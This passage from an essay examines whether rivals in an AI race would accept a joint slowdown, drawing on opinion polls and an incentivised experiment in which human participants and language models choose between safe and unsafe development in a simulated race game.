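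The Fox News question also makes respondents choose between caution and a lead over China, a choice that a joint slowdown is supposed to spare them. Some of the 20% who preferred speed might accept restraint if China did too, and some of the 80% who preferred caution might reject it if they thought China would cheat. Slightly under half of AP-NORC's respondents called competing with China a very important goal for the government, so whether they expect China to comply could change many people's minds.

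A direct test would be to ask people whether they would choose a specific bargain over a race. For example, the United States, China and all the leading companies might slow down for two years, with new treatments arriving up to two years late and the chance of a catastrophe falling from 10% to 8%. Even if a large majority said yes, this would show only that most people prefer the bargain.

Americans also make up only about 4% of the world's population. Attitudes to AI may differ a lot between regions, so these polls are poor evidence of how Indians or Brazilians would answer.

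### A race played for money

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by paying people according to their choices. They set the payoff for each outcome in advance and watch whether players reach the one that is better for both. Because they choose the payoffs themselves, they can't learn from the results whether restraint is better in the real AI race.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company racing against one other participant. Each round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, for an average of nine. The player who was further ahead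 at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in it. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum of 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

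The next table gives the average points a player would earn if both players kept to one action, and then what people actually did. The payoffs follow from Fernández Domingos and Han's formulas.

| | Cap of 10% | Cap of 60% | Cap of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Unsafe against a Safe rival | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Safe against an Unsafe rival | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |
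| Game | Deadlock | Stag hunt | Stag hunt |
| *Safe choices from round 2 on* | *36%* | *44%* | *44%* |

In this simplified game, both players do better when both choose Safe than when both choose Unsafe, provided the cap is above 13%. Below a cap of about 52%, however, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Unsafe. Between 52% and 92% there are two equilibria, one where both choose Safe and one where both choose Unsafe. Above 92%, the only equilibrium is for both to choose Safe.

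With a cap of 90%, two players who always chose Safe would each have earned almost nine times as much as two who always chose Unsafe, yet people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. A winner who chose Unsafe that often had about an even chance of losing everything. Distrust alone doesn't explain these choices. If always Safe and always Unsafe were the only strategies, a player facing the 90% cap should have chosen Safe given even a 3% chance that the rival would do the same. With the 60% cap, that chance had to be at least 68%, yet people behaved almost identically.

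Part of the explanation is that players could switch between Safe and Unsafe during the race. Against someone who always chooses Safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step at very little risk. Always choosing Safe is therefore never an equilibrium once players can respond to each other. When Fernández Domingos and Han added strategies that copy the rival's last move, the equilibria under the two lower caps led to nearly constant Unsafe play. With the 90% cap, the only equilibrium was to start with Safe and then copy the rival, so two players using this strategy choose Safe throughout.

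### What moved the players

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions before the experiment. They expected safer play under the 90% cap than under the 60% cap, but found no difference. They also expected participants' general attitude to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how they raced, but it didn't.

The researchers added the 10% cap later, and people chose Unsafe somewhat more often under it. But 69% of the group with that cap came from South Africa, compared with 23% of the group with the 60% cap. Once the analysis adjusted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the caps were no longer statistically significant from the second round on.

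The rival's last move mattered more. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose it in the next round were more than twice as high, enough to raise a 45% chance to 66%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis in advance, and in their preregistered statistical model the link was weaker and just missed the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057). Still, it fits a lot of research on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, in which people often return cooperation for cooperation. Fudenberg and Koh's case for stable pacing also depends on rivals responding to each other's speed.

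The paper's title emphasizes falling behind more than the results support. Players who were ahead chose Unsafe less often, but only after a round in which both players had chosen Safe, and this effect was significant in one version of the analysis but not in another. After choosing Unsafe themselves, players were no more cautious when they were ahead.

In this game, a setback also hurt only the player who suffered it, and the player who lost the race kept their smaller earnings without risk. An AI catastrophe would destroy the company that held back along with the one that raced. The participants, whose average age was 28, had a few pounds at stake and no colleagues, shareholders or inspectors to answer to. Their choices show that people can miss a jointly better outcome even when the rules are simple and each can see what the other has done, but they are weak evidence about how often company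 heads would do the same.

### When language models play

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up published in August, compared the human participants with seven AI language models playing the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to people, at 54%, while Google's three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

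Each model also played in fewer ways than people did. A computer analysis sorted the sequences of moves into 11 common patterns, and people produced all of them. Three patterns covered 95% of GPT-5-nano's races, and two covered all of Claude Opus 5's. Someone who used a single model to simulate how companies or governments might behave in a race would therefore miss most of the variety that even a few hundred volunteers showed.

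Some models responded more to the risk than people did. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe almost every time under the 10% cap and almost never under the 90% cap, which in each case gives two matched players the highest payoff. Gemini-3-Flash chose Unsafe 100% of the time under the lowest cap and 54% under the highest. GPT-5-nano stayed between 12% and 15% whatever the cap. The rival's last move was the best predictor of Claude Sonnet 5's next move, as it was for people, but not for most of the other models.

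It is unclear how far these results reflect an understanding of the game. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. Its choices also changed when the researchers described the same game in different words.

Instructions also had a large effect. When told to act as an executive with a taste for risk instead of a very cautious one, models chose Unsafe more often, by 50 to 98 percentage points depending on the model. A company that let one of these models decide how fast to go would largely be making the decision itself when it wrote the instructions.
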